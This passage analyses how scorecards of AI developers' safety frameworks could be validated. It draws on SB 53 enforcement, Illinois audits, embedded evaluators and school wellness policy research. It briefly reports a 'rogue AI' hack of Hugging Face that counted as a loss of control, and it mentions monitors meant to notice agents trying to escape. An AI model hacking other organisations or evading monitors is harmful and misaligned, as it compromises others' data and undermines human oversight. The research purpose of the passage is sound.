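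A second accusation, in September, concerned a framework that OpenAI had published in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model on four types of risk, including loss of control, and to assign each type a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the reports on three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project counts at least three violations. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied.

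OpenAI had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. According to the Midas Project, that policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but the Midas Project objects that it had committed to publishing the assessments. The case also shows why rating policies is difficult, since a company may use one document and write another for regulators. A scorecard based on the document for regulators would credit OpenAI with a loss-of-control assessment that outsiders can't find.

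SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing this one, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both, now considers that a mistake. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that results in death or injury, and the attack caused neither. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could compromise another organisation's confidential data.

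When the state sued OpenAI on 16 November, it relied on laws other than SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) says the state accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state wants a court order to change how OpenAI works, and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. The advocacy groups also sued under the unfair competition law, since SB 53 doesn't let private groups sue over noncompliance.

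As far as public reports show, California had not fined any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026. This is poor evidence that developers have followed their frameworks, because the law was less than a year old, investigations are confidential, and no court had decided what counts as a violation. The lack of fines also means that nobody can yet use the law's enforcement record to test the scorecards.

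The law may still produce better evidence for the state than for raters. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks, with companies designing their own precautions and government bodies checking their claims. Every three months, large developers have to send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential, so outside raters can't compare them with the published frameworks.

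## How a scorecard of AI developers could be validated

To find out whether its scores predict what AI developers do, a rater would need to run its own study, using evidence of practice that the developers don't control.

### A study in six steps

The rater should decide what the score is meant to predict before anyone scores a document, because a rater who chooses the outcome afterwards can usually find one that fits. For commitment, a suitable outcome would be the share of a developer's promises due in the next year that it keeps, with a separate figure for promises that required a sacrifice. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* includes a grade for how likely a company is to comply with its own commitments. Researchers could test this grade by checking whether companies with a B keep a larger share of their promises than companies with a D.

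At this stage the rater should also list each framework's promises and decide what would count as breaking them. These are invented examples:

| Promise | Evidence the company doesn't control | Broken if |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | Archived copies of the company's website | The model goes on sale before the report appears |
| Finish tests for dangerous abilities before release | Test records that an outside evaluator reads on the company's own system | A required test ended after the release |
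| Answer staff reports of danger within 30 days | A random sample of reports that an auditor traces | Any report in the sample waited longer |
| Stop training if safeguards fail | Training logs, and interviews with the people who ran the tests | Training continued after the failure |

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in current frameworks are so vague that it is hard to determine whether companies have kept them. If a commitment is too vague to judge, the rater should record it as "can't tell", because counting it as kept would reward vagueness.

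Two teams score the same documents without seeing each other's scores, and publish how closely they agree, using a statistic such as kappa. Removing company names from the documents may do little to hide who wrote them, since anyone who follows the industry will recognise the better-known frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests a Delphi study as one grading method. Graders in a Delphi study discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then change their grades, so only the grades from before the workshop show how far they agree independently.

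People who didn't score the written policies should judge what the companies do, so that a good policy doesn't influence their verdicts. They need the text of a promise to know what to look for, so the rater could show them one promise at a time, without the rest of the framework or its score. The judges should choose which records to read and which staff to interview.

The rater can then compare the policy scores with the record of practice. It should also compare the scores with a simpler forecast, for example that each company will keep the same share of its promises as it did last year. KLD's environmental ratings added almost nothing to what past emissions predicted, and a policy score could fail in the same way.

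The rater should repeat the study with the same rubric after each policy revision and keep earlier promises on the list. If a company deletes a promise to pause before that promise falls due, the rater should record it as withdrawn. Otherwise a company could improve its record by promising less.

### A model from school health

Federal rules require American school districts to have written wellness policies on matters such as food and exercise. Researchers score these policies with the Wellness School Assessment Tool (WellSAT), which measures how much a policy covers and how strong its provisions are. To update the tool, Schwartz, Piekarz-Porter and colleagues surveyed 77 experts, added and removed items partly according to how common these were in a national study of policies, and tested agreement between coders on 50 policies (*Wellness School Assessment Tool Version 3.0*, 2020). The third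 version has 67 items, about as many as SaferAI's rubric. Users have scored nearly 10,000 policies, according to *Development of a Comprehensive Tool for School Health Policy Evaluation*.

A companion instrument, the WellSAT-I, scores practice through interviews. Using it alongside the policy score separates cases that a single score would mix up. A district might forbid teachers to use food as a reward, and teachers might obey or ignore the rule. Without a rule, teachers might avoid the practice anyway or hand out sweets. A district whose teachers ignore the rule needs to enforce it, while one with good practice and no rule only needs to write the rule down.

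*State Wellness Policy Requirement Laws Matter for District Wellness Policy Comprehensiveness* also studied these policies, using a questionnaire. In it, 518 directors of school food services reported whether their district's policy covered each of 11 components and how far the district had carried each one out. According to the article's full title, state laws matter for both the policies and their implementation. If so, policy and practice could match because the same law shapes both, even if nobody in a school reads the policy. The directors were also reporting on work they may have been partly responsible for, a weakness that a study of AI developers should avoid.

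Even a close match between the two WellSAT instruments would be weak evidence about AI developers, because schools are easier to study. There are thousands of districts, and federal rules require them all to cover similar topics. Pupils can see whether they get physical education lessons, and lunch menus aren't confidential. Schools serve lunch every day, while a developer may go years without having to decide whether to halt a model. Districts also seem more willing to take part in research. *Can Monitoring Make It Happen?* reports that 548 of the 633 school food authorities in its sample (87%) agreed to participate, while only five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index returned its survey.

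### How much nine companies can show

In a study of nine companies, the rank correlation between scores and conduct has to reach about 0.70 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the scorecard quite useful, the result would be significant only about one time in four.

A standard approximation gives the number of companies needed to detect a true correlation r:

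n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. For r = 0.5, z is about 0.549 and n is about 29, more than twice the number of developers whose frameworks SaferAI scored. Unreliable scores or patchy records of conduct would raise the required n further.

A significant correlation from nine companies would probably be larger than the true correlation. Only correlations of about 0.70 or more would be significant, so a study that detected a true correlation of 0.5 would report it as at least 0.70. The 95% confidence interval around a result of 0.70 would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. A rater should publish that interval, since it is consistent with both a nearly useless scorecard and an excellent one.

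#### Testing promise by promise

If nine developers each have 20 promises that fall due, the study can examine 180 promises. The same managers and budget affect all of a company's promises, so they aren't independent evidence. If a fifth of the variation in whether promises are kept comes from differences between companies, the 180 promises provide about as much information as 38 independent ones, by the formula used earlier for employees grouped by site (180 / (1 + 19 × 0.2)).

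A researcher can avoid much of this problem by comparing firm and hedged promises made by the same company, because neither company size nor openness could explain a difference between them. If developers kept 70% of their firm promises and 50% of their hedged ones, a study with 90 of each would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would show which promises to believe, but a rater might still not know which companies are committed. The result would also depend on how the researcher treated hedged promises that nobody could prove broken.

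#### Following companies over time

Repeated scoring lets a researcher compare each company with its own past. If a developer strengthens its policy on staff reports in March, she can check whether it responds to those reports faster by September. Nine companies observed every six months for three years would provide 54 observations, although successive observations of one company would resemble each other. If responses became faster before March, the new policy may only describe a change the company had already made. The policy would still be accurate, but it wouldn't show that writing it had improved anything.

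#### Studying costly decisions

Some of the best evidence of commitment will come from a few decisions in which a developer had much to lose by following its policy. A researcher should choose these cases by the event that triggered the promise, such as a model reaching a danger threshold, and include every case she can find. If she studied only decisions that became news, she would miss cases in which a manager quietly followed or ignored the policy.

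One possible case arose in November 2026, when METR published a review of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its Responsible Scaling Policy. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy.

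A researcher could find out who at Anthropic decides whether the company has crossed the threshold, what the policy then requires, and what the company would give up by complying. She would also need to know whether the company had considered changing the threshold. One such case isn't enough to rank nine companies, but it can show more about a company's readiness to make sacrifices than a long record of publishing reports on time.

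### Evidence from employees

An outside body could survey AI developers' staff confidentially, using its own money or a grant. Staff may know whether a manager shortened a required test or ignored a warning. The body would publish totals for each company but not for small groups of staff.

Fear could keep many employees from answering. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who have read about them may hesitate to describe their work to a stranger.

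Whistleblowers can provide much more detail about a single decision. Illinois' SB 315, an AI safety law enacted in 2026, requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel for reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the person who made a report must get monthly updates, and officers and directors must get quarterly summaries. Outside raters would not normally see the reports or summaries. Employees can also use a hotline run by the state's attorney general.

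Frightened staff stay silent, so the number of whistleblowers is a poor basis for ranking companies. Whistleblowers are more useful for finding costly decisions to investigate, because a survey of 200 employees could easily miss the three people who attended the meeting where such a decision was made.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a developer and see information that it doesn't publish. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give such a team "employee-like access". Part of the team's job would be to check whether the company adheres to its safety practices and commitments, which would produce the evidence a validation study needs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge that month.

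The two companies have since agreed to different terms with different evaluators. The terms in the table come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

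| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
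| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | Two reports, but nothing from talks with staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models and selected tests of their behaviour | A report on released models only, with redactions |

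Payment arrangements also vary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay the consultancy Accenture to work as an evaluator, and was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

OpenAI's programme mostly examines models. METR will assess the company's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding desired results. Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The evaluators' work could show whether OpenAI's monitors would notice an agent trying to escape, but it is less likely to show whether managers followed the company's framework when they decided to release a model.

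Limits on access may also affect what assessors find. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to approved staff and must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR, the radio network that produced the report, that no assessor can read messages in OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

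Companies are also harder to compare when different teams evaluate them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that negotiators were discussing a ban on evaluators working inside two developers at once. The ban would protect trade secrets, but if a strict team examined one company and a lenient team another, the second company would look more committed. The teams could reduce this risk by first judging the same invented cases and comparing their verdicts.

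More developers may follow. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceXAI among the six companies that in September signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. The accord covers five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, but not Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek. Leaving out these four would remove most of the low scorers, and a correlation is usually weaker when the scores vary less.

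### Audits under Illinois law

SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor must check compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) and assess the company's internal controls for compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require no such audit.

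The developer hires and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois bill, the payment can't depend on the result, and neither party may have any other financial interest in the other, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the auditor gets everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents.

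The public will see much less. The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

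An audit report would be much more useful for validating a scorecard if it listed the promises the auditor tested, with a verdict on each. A summary that only called the developer compliant would be of little use, because if every developer passed, the audits could not confirm any ranking. The auditor would also have to trace actual decisions, such as the approval of a model that had come close to a danger threshold.

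### Cost, secrecy and independence

Scoring the policies would take far less work than examining what the companies do in practice. With SaferAI's 65 criteria, two teams would produce 1,170 scores for nine companies. At half an hour per score, that would take 585 hours, or about 15 weeks of work for one person. Apollo's six people will spend 24 person-months examining a limited set of questions about practice at one company, and the same effort at nine companies would take 18 person-years.

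A rater could save money by checking a random sample of promises, but a small sample is imprecise. If a developer kept 70% of its promises, a sample of ten could be off by 28 percentage points in either direction, and a sample of 40 by 14 points. Hurried investigations may also be less reliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. The industry could afford to pay for more time. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

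Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anthropic redacted much of METR's November report, and McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the company's progress would help others progress faster. A validation study needs less detail. For example, an evaluator could report that a company finished a required test before release without describing the test.

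A company might still redact the verdicts that embarrass it, so the rater should publish the number of missing verdicts and the range of scores possible given those gaps. If a company kept 12 of 20 promises, broke three and withheld the verdict on five, it kept between 60% and 85% of them. Transluce plans to disclose which requests for access OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which would help readers judge how much the gaps matter.

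The objection about independence is harder to answer. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because Anthropic can withdraw its access and some METR staff, as METR acknowledges, have strong social ties to people at AI companies. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, but Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic agrees that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

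Favouritism distorts a ranking more than general leniency does, because developers that the evaluators know well would rise above the others. A second evaluator with no ties to the company could judge a sample of the same records under the same confidentiality rules, and the rater could publish how often the two agreed.

An auditor under SB 315 also has a reason to please the developer, which can hire someone else next year, even though the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors and rotate them between companies. The same auditors would then examine several developers, which would also make the verdicts easier to compare.
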